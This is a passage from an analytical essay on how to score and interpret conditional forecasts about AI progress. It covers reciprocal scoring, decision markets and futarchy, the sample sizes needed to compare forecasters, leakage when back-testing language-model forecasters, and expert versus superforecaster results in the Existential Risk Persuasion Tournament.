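Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, consider two questions about US deaths, one assuming the government requires masks for at least three months and the other assuming it doesn't. A mandate is most likely when many people are dying, so even a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could honestly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

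They propose changing the condition so that forecasters suppose the government introduces the policy immediately, with everything else the same in the short run. Forecasters then no longer have to think about what would lead politicians to act. The policy has to be immediate because, if the mandate were a year away, forecasters would have to imagine every state the pandemic might be in by then.

But such a question will almost never resolve, so Karger and colleagues score forecasters on how well they predict the median answer of a separate group. Forecasters who expect that group to be careful and honest should do best by working out the truth themselves.

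The researchers tested this on ten ordinary questions, on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They scored 428 people on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, scored 423 on the actual results, and told 433 that nobody would score them. The two scored groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, and both groups beat the unscored group. When the researchers compared whole distributions, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the group scored on results (p = 0.03).

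So the method does make people try, but the experiment can't show that it produces good causal estimates, because all ten questions were predictions. The method would also miss a shared error, because AI experts with the same mistaken view of what compute does will predict each other's answers very well.

### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional bets to make decisions. In a decision market, people bet on an outcome separately for each possible action, and they get their money back on bets about actions the organisation doesn't take. Hanson calls the use of decision markets by governments *futarchy*.

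Refunds give traders a reason to mislead, as the forecaster in an earlier section did by understating one research programme's prospects so that the funder would choose the other. Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010, showing that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for every trader.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a way around this. The decision maker gives every action some chance, picks one at random using those chances, and divides the score for the chosen action by its chance. If action a has the chance d(a), and a forecaster expects a score of s(a) for the forecast about it, the total expected score is

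Σ d(a) × s(a)/d(a) = Σ s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so forecasters gain nothing by influencing the decision. Chen and colleagues also prove that every action must have some chance of being taken. If the decision maker will certainly not take an action, no payment depends on forecasts about it, so no rule can reward honest ones.

This requires the decision maker to sometimes do something that looks like a bad idea. The organisers' maximum possible payout also grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero.

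Less demanding versions randomize only occasionally. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a 20, the bets count and the decision is made by coin toss. On any other roll, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker is free to choose, including by following the market. A commenter on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* would run 1,000 markets on different questions and void all but one, chosen at random.

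In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept. Passing up a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

Amazon's capital expenditure won't be assigned at random, but a public body that gives researchers free computing time could choose by lot among applicants it rates about equally. Forecasters could then predict how much the winners' results would exceed the losers'. The lottery would measure compute's effect on small research groups, which may be very different from its effect on OpenAI.

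### The dispute over futarchy

Dynomight's 2025 post criticises futarchy on the grounds that conditional markets reveal correlations, even when the market itself makes the decision. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had already made the general point. Dynomight's post adds an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund the bets on the other.

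Based on what anyone knows at the start, coin A is the better choice. But suppose traders will discover the truth about B before the market closes. Someone who pays 90 cents for B makes 10 cents if it always lands heads. If it always lands tails, traders will abandon it, the organisers will flip A, and the buyer will get the 90 cents back. Buying B is therefore profitable at almost any price below $1, so its price rises far above A's.

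Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about B a day before closing. Traders did bid B well above A before the reveal. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are badly biased, but says the bias arises only when traders set prices first, information arrives next, and the decision comes last. Organisers can avoid it by deciding straight after the market sets its prices and by letting insiders trade. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can run a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

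One commenter on Dynomight's post argues that traders can safely overpay only while they expect a refund, so the bias mainly affects options that are unlikely to win. The market might then still pick the best option, even though its prices for the others are wrong.

Hanson's reply is convincing for an organisation that controls its own decisions, but it doesn't help anyone evaluating AI forecasts. Forecasters might answer in January, before companies see new models in the spring and set their budgets in the summer. Hanson says to avoid this order, but the evaluators can't change it.

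### What happens to the scores

In the benchmark example, two forecasters, Jonas and Kavya, both know the whole table. Jonas reports the conditional forecasts, 70% with big budgets and 54% without. Kavya reports what she thinks the budgets would cause, 64% and 60%. Evaluators score them by squared error, which forecasters minimise in expectation by reporting the average they expect.

When budgets are big, the score is 74% four times in five and 54% otherwise. Jonas's average penalty is 0.8 × 4² + 0.2 × 16² = 64, and Kavya's is 10² = 100. Ordinary budgets give the same two averages. Jonas deserves the better score because the evaluators asked for a prediction and his was better. If a government set the budgets by lottery instead, his average penalty would rise to 136 and Kavya's would stay at 100.

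So scoring a conditional forecast as a prediction is fair, even if it would be useless to someone choosing a budget. The trouble starts when evaluators interpret what is left over. Suppose both forecasters assumed ordinary budgets, budgets were big, and the score was 74%:

| | Original forecast | With realized budgets | Scenario error | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 54% | 70% | 16 points | 4 points |
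| Kavya | 60% | 64% | 4 points | 10 points |

Kavya was exactly right about how capabilities respond to money. Her 10-point error comes from the breakthrough, although it looks like a mistake about that response. Only 4 of the 16 points counted as Jonas's scenario error are due to the money.

More data won't correct this. If the breakthrough were unrelated to budgets, Kavya's errors would average out to zero over many cases. But because the breakthrough makes big budgets more likely, results will on average be 6 points above her forecast when budgets are big and 6 points below it when they are ordinary. Climate scientists had less reason to worry about this when they put realized emissions into old models, since warming has had little effect on how much people emit.

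The log-score identity doesn't establish causal direction either, because the joint penalty also splits exactly into a part for the outcome and a part for the driver given the outcome.

Before evaluators attribute response error to a wrong model of how capabilities respond to a driver, they therefore need to know that the forecaster was making a causal claim and that nothing else moved the driver and outcome together. They should ask every forecaster whether the forecast is causal, and score causal and non-causal forecasts separately.

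### Partial remedies and their costs

Evaluators can choose a driver whose value is settled early. If the outcome is the best score at the end of 2028, they could use capital expenditure in the first half of 2027, which can't be a reaction to the success of models released in 2028. Dynomight discusses the same approach for a company that may fire its chief executive. Traders bet on what the share price will be in two years if the dismissal happens within the next month, so a later fall in the price can't have caused the dismissal.

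The driver and the outcome can still share a hidden cause. In Dynomight's example, a billionaire has just bought the company and may hate the chief executive enough to ruin it. A dismissal would be a sign of that hatred, and so bad news for shareholders even if the chief executive was terrible. AI developers see their own unreleased models before outsiders do, so even early spending may reflect good news that forecasters don't have. Early drivers may also be less informative about the outcome, and once their values are public, conditioning on them adds nothing.

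Evaluators can vary the date in a condition to see how much forecasters treat it as evidence about other events. Suppose companies could commit to their 2028 budgets either in January 2027, before anyone knows whether there will be a breakthrough, or in December. Jonas's two forecasts should differ by 4 points if the companies decide in January and by 16 if they decide in December. For regulation, evaluators could ask separately about a limit that passes before any serious accident and one that passes after. But an early decision may also give the money or the law longer to work, so differences between dates may not come only from what forecasters infer about other events. Each extra date also leaves fewer resolved cases per branch.

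Question writers can also specify what is held constant. If Jonas and Kavya forecast each row of the table separately, both will say that big budgets add 4 points. But big budgets without a breakthrough, and a breakthrough without big budgets, each have only a 10% chance. Evaluators will mostly see cases where both or neither occurs, and those provide little evidence about the effect of either alone.

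They also have to hold constant whatever affects both spending and capabilities, but not anything that spending itself changes. Whitfill and his co-authors, for example, assume that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. If so, holding algorithms constant would leave out part of compute's effect on capabilities.

Shocks from outside AI avoid much of this problem. If an earthquake stops a large chip factory, forecasters learn that compute will be scarcer, but they learn almost nothing about how good the models are. For political decisions, Dynomight cites Hanson's suggestion to count bets only if an election is nearly tied, so that the winner is close to random. The AI equivalent would be to score forecasts that depend on a bill only if it passes or fails by a vote or two.

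Even these comparisons can mislead, since a narrow result may itself cause unrest, and a factory closure may push developers to use their chips more efficiently. Evaluators might also wait years for a suitable shock. That shock would show the effect of a sudden loss of compute, but planned growth may not have the opposite effect.

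## Collect enough conditional forecasts that resolve

Suppose evaluators want to know which of two forecasters has the better response function. On each scored question they subtract one Brier penalty from the other, and then they average the differences. The number of independent questions they need is

n = (2.8 × s / d)²,

where d is the average difference they want to be able to detect, and s is the standard deviation of the differences from one question to the next. The factor of 2.8 gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If d is 0.02 and s is 0.15, they need 21² = 441 scored questions. If each question depends on a scenario with a 20% chance of happening, they have to ask about 2,205.

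A difference of 0.02 in average Brier penalty is worth detecting, because the gaps between language models can be that small. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave 1,499 questions to several models. Gemini 3 Pro did best with an average penalty of 0.134, while GPT-5 averaged 0.149 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.179. Evaluators who could detect only differences of 0.06 or more couldn't reliably tell any of these three apart.

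It takes fewer questions to show which forecaster is more accurate when their forecasts differ a lot. Forecasters A and B, from an earlier section, gave 80% and 50% to an outcome in the branch that happened. 56 questions like that one would be enough if A's probability is right, and 87 if B's is. But it would take about 660 questions to tell an accurate 70% forecast from an inaccurate 60% one. Bosse and colleagues use that example to explain why forecasting needs large samples.

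### Where forecasts are lost

Scenarios that don't happen are only one source of losses. This table shows how many questions evaluators would have to ask to end up with 441 scored ones, as the losses accumulate:

| Loss | Share that survives | Single-scenario questions | Conditional pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario doesn't happen | 20% (100% for a pair) | 2,205 | 441 |
| The platform annuls the question | 92% | 2,397 | 479 |
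| Nobody knows the model's training compute | 30% | 8,089 | 1,618 |
| One of the two forecasters skips the question | 70% | 11,556 | 2,311 |

The 92% comes from Metaculus's historical annulment rate of about 8%, which Bosse and colleagues reported. The 30% comes from Costa's audit, in which 8 of 27 closed systems had a compute figure, and the 70% is a guess.

One branch of a pair always applies, so evaluators can score a forecast from every pair as long as both questions resolve. If a condition has a 20% chance of being met, a question about that scenario alone leaves them with no forecast to score in the other 80% of cases. But pairing doesn't make the rare branch occur more often. With 2,205 pairs and a 20% condition, evaluators would score about 1,764 forecasts on the No branch and 441 on the Yes branch. If they mainly want to know what happens after a surge in compute, they still have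 to ask 2,205 questions to get those 441 forecasts.

They may also overestimate how often conditions will be met. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* finds that users of Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook, tended to overestimate the chance that questions would resolve Yes, apparently more so for questions with longer time horizons. If forecasters give conditions a 20% chance but 12% are met, 2,205 questions yield 265 scored forecasts instead of 441.

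A fallback source can prevent some questions about compute from being annulled. For its question on a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the RAND Forecasting Initiative will use developers' statements or, failing that, Epoch AI's estimates. If neither is available, its staff will consult experts or other research organisations, and every forecaster's score may then depend on an expert's guess.

Experts often answer too few of the same questions to be compared with one another. McCaslin and colleagues let experts choose between a three-question and a six-question survey, and selected the questions at random from a set of 13. Two experts who each answered six questions would share 2.8 on average, and two who each answered three would share 0.7. Random selection did prevent experts from choosing the easy questions.

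### One date gives one value of compute

If all 441 questions resolve on the same date, they depend on the same compute, investment and laws. Lena, a new forecaster in the benchmark contest, thinks better methods will add 15 points to the best benchmark score next year whatever happens to compute, and that each tenfold increase in compute will add another 5. Ana thinks each tenfold increase will add 20 points and expects no gain from methods alone. If compute grows tenfold, both forecast a best score of 60%, so their forecasts are rated equally accurate.

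If Ana and Lena have similar views about other benchmarks, they will tie even across a thousand of them. But if a law froze compute at today's level, Ana would forecast 40% and Lena 55%. The thousand results test both response functions at only one value of the driver, so they provide no evidence about the slopes. Conditional pairs have the same problem, because all pairs with the same parent question resolve on the same branch. A thousand pairs would give a thousand scored forecasts for tenfold growth and none for anything less.

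Questions that resolve together also share luck, since a new training method may raise every score at once. If the differences in penalty on n questions have a correlation r with each other, those questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 441 questions are worth 19, and no number of questions is worth more than 20.

Adding dates helps, but slowly if compute grows at a similar rate every year. Suppose shared luck moves each year's scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, and evaluators compare years when compute grows 4× with years when it grows 6×. Ana expects scores to differ by 3.5 points between the two kinds of year and Lena expects 0.9, a disagreement of 2.6 points. By the formula at the start of this section, evaluators would need 56 such pairs of years to find out who is right. If compute growth differed tenfold between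 the years, two pairs would be enough.

### Conditional forecasts collected so far

Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament of only conditional questions that ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024. Metaculus planned to add one pair a week, about 60 in total, and listed 50. It doesn't seem to have published how many it scored or how accurate the forecasts were. If it scored all 50, evaluators could reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more between two people who answered everything.

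Many of the questions could realistically test only one branch. *Forecasting the Metaculus Conditional*, a blog post from early 2024, goes through eight of them. Forecasters gave a 4% chance that UN troops would be in Gaza at the end of May, and a 99% chance that Elon Musk would be chairman of Twitter that month. Scoring 441 forecasts on a branch with a 4% chance would take about 11,000 pairs. Other conditions hardly changed the forecast. The crowd gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of winning the election if he debated Joe Biden and 48% if he didn't.

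A scored pair can provide little information about forecasting skill, as one of the Cup's AI questions shows. On Metaculus, 28 people forecast whether developers would pause training a language model because of a dangerous capability. The condition was that a model passed a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (roughly, copying itself and keeping itself running without help) before 2025. Both the condition and the question about a pause resolved No. The crowd had given a pause a 1% chance if the condition resolved No, which earns a Brier penalty of 0.0001. A 3% forecast would have earned a penalty of 0.0009.

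*Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* describes a rare set of conditional forecasts with published scores. In 2020, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of five US indicators from Hypermind, a forecasting company, conditional on whether Trump would win that year's election. When the results for 2022 came in, the forecasts for GDP and the stock market were better than chance, defined as an even spread over all the allowed values. The forecasts for COVID-19 deaths, employment and national happiness were worse than chance.

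The gap between the forecasts for the two branches was also small compared with the errors. Forecasters expected the US to rank 19.9th in the World Happiness Report if Trump won and 18.4th if he didn't, but it ranked 15th. The error in the COVID-19 forecast was about 13 times the gap between its branches. The post suggests being wary of a gap that is smaller than the method's usual error. All five questions depended on the same election, so only the forecasts for the branch in which Trump lost could be tested.

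Adding forecasters doesn't solve that problem. Karger and colleagues surveyed 560 people, but everyone's growth forecasts for 2030 will resolve under the same AI scenario.

McCaslin and colleagues name labour as a primary limitation of the conditional trees. Eight people wrote the questions, each starting with several drafts. Answering 2,205 questions at the main survey's pace of about 20 minutes each would take a forecaster 735 hours, or more than 18 working weeks. Experts were willing to give interviews but much less willing to judge the questions afterwards, and only four to six answered each one.

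To save the experts' time, McCaslin et al. had five colleagues who knew the experts' views shortlist questions for them. The colleagues' ratings correlated only weakly with the experts' own. Experts ranked a question about AI systems making purchases autonomously second among the questions for 2030, though it had been picked at random from those that both the colleagues and the superforecasters had rated low. The researchers suggest that future projects write only one or two questions per interview, and perhaps use language models or a paid crowd to draft and filter them.

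The first tree questions resolve in 2030, but the conditional forecasts are about human extinction by 2100, so nobody can score them normally for decades. A Metaculus series based on the trees, which includes four conditional pairs, ends in July 2100. Asking the participants again in 2030, as McCaslin and colleagues propose, would only test how well people predict their own changes of mind.

### Better thresholds and more varied cases

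The easiest way to reduce the number of pairs needed is to move the condition's threshold. If a condition has a 20% chance, evaluators need 2,205 pairs to score 441 forecasts on the rarer branch. If they set the threshold at the median forecast for the driver, each branch has about a 50% chance, and 882 pairs are enough.

A threshold at the median is also better for measuring the slope over many independent cases, even though it puts the average driver values of the two branches closer together. If uncertainty about the driver is normally distributed and the response is linear, a yes/no condition at the median preserves 64% of the information in the driver's exact value, compared with 49% for a condition with a 20% chance. Response curves preserve all of it because evaluators can interpolate to the value that occurred, but evaluators still get only one value per date.

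Short horizons provide more resolution dates, with four a year for quarterly questions. But if compute grows 5× a year, it grows only 1.5× in a quarter. Under Ana's rule that is worth 3.5 points, which the quirks of one benchmark could easily hide. Results from short horizons also may not apply to longer forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues point out that most studies of forecasting accuracy cover at most two years, and that questions in one well-known tournament were open for an average of 214 days.

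Comparing models of different sizes at one date measures the slope more directly. Suppose a developer trains three models with the same methods, with the smaller two using a tenth and a hundredth of the largest model's compute. If Ana and Lena both expect 60% for the largest, Ana's rule gives 40% and 20% for the others, while Lena's gives 55% and 50%. One release could show who is closer, because luck shared by all three models has little effect on the differences between their results.

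Evaluators would probably have to use open-weight families, whose training compute is usually public. They would also have to run some of the tests themselves, since none of the open-weight systems in Costa's audit had a METR time horizon. If the developer trained the small models on the large one's output, the small models will score higher than expected from their own compute, and the slope will look too flat.

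The slope across model sizes also differs from the slope over time. In Whitfill et al.'s equation, extra compute improves models directly and also allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Comparing models that share algorithms shows only the direct effect, α. The effect over time is α × (1 + λ/β), which is twice α if λ and β are equal. Forecasters therefore need to know which effect the question is about.

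Companies and countries also differ in how much compute they have at any one date. But a company with more compute may have better researchers and more data, so comparing companies has the shared-cause problem from the previous section. These comparisons are more useful for testing predictions about particular companies than for measuring the effect of compute. Few countries have leading developers, so there are few to compare.

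### Language models as question writers and forecasters

Language models can reduce the labour. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built a system that turned 2,500 news articles and revenue forecasts into 14,073 draft questions over six days in autumn 2025. Checks for quality, ambiguity and duplicates left 1,499, which other AI agents resolved a few months later. An expert who checked 100 of the questions by hand averaged 13 minutes each, so checking 2,205 at that rate would take about 478 hours.

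The expert thought that three of the 100 should have been annulled, which implies a rate of about 4%, half of Metaculus's. In all three cases the necessary data weren't available, and in two the sources the question allowed didn't publish them. Missing data is also the usual problem with training compute. AI capabilities wasn't among the 12 topics that Bosse and colleagues identified, so a set of questions about AI would probably have a higher annulment rate.

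The agents also resolved two of the 100 questions the wrong way round. If 2% of results are reversed at random, the average advantage of an accurate 70% forecast over a 60% one falls from 0.010 to 0.0084, and evaluators need about 950 questions to detect it instead of 660. All 1,499 questions were due to resolve within 11 weeks, so a similar set about AI would still test response functions at roughly one level of compute.

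Language models can also make the forecasts, and they don't skip tedious questions. Metaculus has compared 65 bots using the same prompt. FutureSearch sells a tool that, according to its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. Evaluators could use such tools to collect a full response curve for every question. But the results would show how well the bots understand AI progress, and wouldn't make up for missing answers from human experts.

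Back-testing, which means asking for forecasts of past events, would let evaluators ask only about conditions that happened, so 441 questions would be enough. It would also let them choose periods in which compute grew at very different rates. But a language model may have seen the outcomes in its training data.

Questions can also give away their answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has a language model write questions that a news article can settle beyond dispute. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that yes/no questions written from news are biased toward events that happened. A question about a very specific event probably exists because the event was in the news, so a forecaster who knows this can do well by answering Yes. Adding similar questions that resolve the other way only partly fixes this. Evaluators can check for such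 clues by training a weak classifier on the questions and measuring how often it predicts the answer correctly.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. The model may avoid mentioning later events in its reasoning but still get a better Brier score because it knows about them. *TEMPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason only from evidence available before a given date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation into separate claims, dates each one, and estimates how much the leaked claims influence the forecast. Both methods work on the model's reasoning, so they may miss knowledge that affects the probability without appearing in the explanation.

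*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) estimates the effect by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved afterwards, using something like the crowd's forecast at the time to adjust for differences in difficulty. If a model's average Brier penalty is 0.10 on the older questions and 0.16 on equally hard newer ones, the back-test understates the model's error by 0.06, three times the difference evaluators were hoping to detect. The exact cutoff is often uncertain, so evaluators should repeat the calculation with several possible dates.

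Conditional questions have an advantage in back-tests because evaluators give the model the driver's value, so it does no harm if the model already learned in training how much compute grew in 2024. The model still must not have learned the benchmark scores, which is hard to ensure for well-known benchmarks. A fixed formula like Owen's, which predicts scores from training compute, can't have memorized them, but the person who chose its form may already have known the later results.

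## Compare two forecaster groups after correcting for the drivers

Evaluators can average driver scores and response scores over a whole group, which helps to explain why experts beat generalists or lost to them. There are four possible results:

| | Experts closer on the outcome, given the drivers | Generalists closer on the outcome, given the drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts closer on the drivers | Prefer the experts on both, unless they only expected more of everything | Ask experts how much compute there will be, and generalists what it will do |
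| Generalists closer on the drivers | Ask generalists how much compute there will be, and experts what it will do | Prefer the generalists on both, unless they only expected less of everything |

None of the four cells proves skill, because a group that is just more optimistic can end up in any of them, depending on how outcomes differ from expectations. Suppose the experts are more optimistic than the other group, both about compute and about what it does. If compute and benchmark scores are both higher than everyone expected, the experts win on both the driver and the response. If compute is higher than expected but benchmark scores are lower than expected for that much compute, they win on the driver and lose on the response.

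A better test of skill is whether a group can tell which benchmarks will rise most. Suppose four benchmarks rise by 20, 30, 40 and 50 points at the realized level of compute. The experts expected 35 points for each, and the generalists expected 5, 15, 25 and 35. Across questions,

mean squared error = (average signed error)² + variance of the signed errors.

The experts score 0 + 125 = 125 and the generalists score 15² + 0 = 225. The experts score better, although they predicted no difference between the benchmarks and the generalists predicted every difference exactly. If every benchmark had risen 15 points less, the generalists would have scored 0 and the experts 350.

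### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT, whose spending and price forecasts served earlier as inputs to Bio Anchors, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants and 172 questions. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But a table in another post by Hadshar shows 88 superforecasters answering one question, so there were probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

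Participants forecast how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They also forecast the price of computing and the gain in training efficiency since AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The outcomes included scores on MMLU, MATH (competition mathematics) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

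| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest experiment by 2024, median | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending, 2024–2050 | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Yearly growth in training efficiency, 2024–2030 | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Probability given to the MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Probability given to the MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| Probability given to the QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
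| Probability given to the Olympiad result | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The growth ranges run from each group's median 5th percentile to its median 95th. The superforecasters' median spending forecasts were about $100 million for 2030 and $300 million for 2050.

The top three rows and the bottom four use different groups of experts. Only five to seven AI specialists answered the driver questions, so Hadshar included all 14 to 19 experts who did, about a third of whom worked in other fields. The probabilities come only from AI specialists.

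The experts were very probably closer on spending. Their median was closer if the realized figure was above $46 million, which is equally far from both groups' medians in ratio terms. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, were between $43 million and $50 million, and any costlier run by the end of 2024 would raise the realized figure. Both groups also expected far too little growth if the recent rate of 3.5× a year, or 250% growth, is a guide. Hadshar quotes written rationales in which some teams argued that costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years.

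Part of this miss came from an out-of-date starting point, because OpenAI hadn't yet announced GPT-4 when participants made their forecasts. Hadshar converts the superforecasters' median price forecast for 2024 to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Multiplying that by $35 million gives about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-4 had already used before the tournament closed.

Which group's efficiency forecast was closer depends on the source used to score it. Participants were forecasting a published table that its maintainers rarely updated. Its last figure, a 44-fold gain, dates from May 2019. If evaluators use that table, efficiency hasn't grown since then, and the superforecasters' lower range is closer. Epoch AI's research from late 2022 found that the compute required halved about every nine months. That is growth of 2.5× a year, which is closer to the experts' range.

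### Who was right about the benchmarks

Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The experts gave the four AI results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. These forecasts are unconditional, so they don't show which group was closer given the drivers. The tournament probably belongs in the top row of the two-by-two table, but its column is unknown.

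The experts' lead also looks a lot like general optimism. Their odds were between 2.7 and 4.3 times the superforecasters' on all four questions. Multiplying the superforecasters' odds by 3.4 on each question would give probabilities of 26%, 21%, 46% and 7%, all within five percentage points of the experts' forecasts. The two groups mostly agreed about which results were more likely, but the experts gave all of them higher probabilities.

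All four surprises were upward, so a group that expected more of everything was bound to win. *Language models surprised us*, which draws on forecasting competitions from 2021 and 2022, found that machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people hadn't expected such fast progress. By 2025 the bias was smaller, so optimism would have helped less. In the survey of that year's benchmarks reviewed by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low.

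On the climate questions, the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this time progress was slow, so the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. These experts were climate specialists, so the results may reflect experts' optimism about their own field, and they don't show that any one person is optimistic about everything.

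The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

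The Olympiad result is weaker evidence than it looks. Systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in July 2025, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If one more problem had been as hard as the sixth, the systems would probably have missed gold, and the superforecasters' lower probability would have looked better.

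### Recover a response from paired forecasts

The tournament didn't ask for benchmark scores at a stated level of spending. But anyone who forecast both spending and a benchmark provided a pair of numbers, and evaluators can look at how the pairs vary from person to person. For person i in one group, let x be the logarithm of the spending forecast and y the benchmark forecast. The regression is

yᵢ = a + b × xᵢ + eᵢ,

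where a and b are the intercept and slope that fit the group best, and e is whatever is left over. At the realized spending x*, the group's expected outcome is

a + b × x* = average y + b × (x* − average x).

Here is an invented example with four people in each group:

| Superforecasters: spending | Benchmark score | Experts: spending | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 41% | $20 million | 47% |
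| $20 million | 41% | $40 million | 49% |
| $40 million | 51% | $80 million | 61% |
| $80 million | 51% | $160 million | 63% |

The slope is 4 points per doubling of spending for the superforecasters and 6 for the experts. Suppose spending turns out to be $160 million and the score 65%. That spending is 2.5 doublings above the superforecasters' average and 1.5 above the experts', so

superforecasters: 46 + 4 × 2.5 = 56%,

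experts: 55 + 6 × 1.5 = 64%.

| | Average forecast | At realized spending | Scenario error | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 46% | 56% | 10 points | 9 points |
| Experts | 55% | 64% | 9 points | 1 point |

The experts' forecast was 9 points closer. On these numbers, they predicted both investment and its effect better, but 8 of the 9 points come from predicting the effect.

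### Why the slope can mislead

The regression shows what people who expect high spending also expect of benchmarks. That isn't necessarily what any of them would say if told that spending will be high. Some people simply expect AI to do well in every respect. Suppose that everyone in a group believes one more doubling of spending adds β points, and that a person's general optimism t adds a further γ × t. The slope across people is then

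b = β + γ × cov(t, x) / var(x),

where the last fraction measures how strongly optimism goes with high spending forecasts. If the superforecasters' slope of 4 were made up of 1 point of belief and 3 of optimism, they would really have forecast 46 + 1 × 2.5 = 48.5% at $160 million. Their scenario error would be 2.5 points and their response error 16.5.

Evaluators could try to control for optimism by using each person's forecasts about hydrogen and carbon capture, which have little to do with AI spending. This would account for general optimism but not for enthusiasm about AI in particular.

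People also had different reasons for the same spending forecast. Some tournament teams expected low spending because better algorithms and cheaper chips would make big budgets unnecessary, which is compatible with high benchmark scores. Others thought developers were running out of text to train on, or that companies would "come to their senses", both of which suggest lower scores. If the first kind of reasoning is common, the slope across people could be flat or even negative, even if everyone in the group believes that spending raises scores. Careless spending forecasts also flatten the slope.

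The samples are very small. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval is 17 points either side of the superforecasters' 56% and 11 points either side of the experts' 64%, so the difference between their response errors could be due to chance. In the tournament, 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each driver question, and fewer may have also answered a given benchmark question. Real forecasts would probably scatter more widely than those in the example. With a typical scatter of 15 points around the line and the same spread of spending forecasts, the margin would be about 13 points for 32 superforecasters and 28 for six AI specialists. Realized spending may also fall outside the range a group forecast, as it does for the superforecasters in the example, and the line must then be extrapolated.

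Participants weren't independent either, because they discussed their forecasts in teams. Forecasts from the same team may therefore be more alike than the regression assumes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months. On spending, however, the experts began well above the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after discussion, so the final forecasts understate how much the groups originally differed.

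### Two other substitutes for conditional questions

Evaluators can put both groups' driver forecasts into one outside model. Besides Bio Anchors, Hadshar used Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from scaling laws. It gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. When asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75% and the experts said 16%. Measured in log-odds, drivers explain only 31% of the disagreement, although they seem to explain all of it in percentage points because the gap is about 12 points both times. The model's estimates are also about 49 points above each group's direct forecast, so the model is a poor substitute for either group's response function.

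The tournament's organisers asked some conditional questions in a follow-up survey. Superforecasters put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, and AI specialists put it at 6%. Their unconditional estimates of extinction risk from AI were 0.225% and 2%. Superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, and the experts as a whole gave it 25%. If the superforecasters used 25% and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would rise to about 0.33%, closing 6% of the gap between the groups. If the AI specialists used 13%, their estimate would fall to about 1.36%, closing 36% of the gap. Either way, most of the disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists, much as the economists mostly disagreed about growth within a given AI scenario. The calculation is rough because it mixes group medians, the 25% comes from all the experts, not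 just the AI specialists, and the conditional question didn't specify that AI causes the extinction.

### An analysis plan to register in advance

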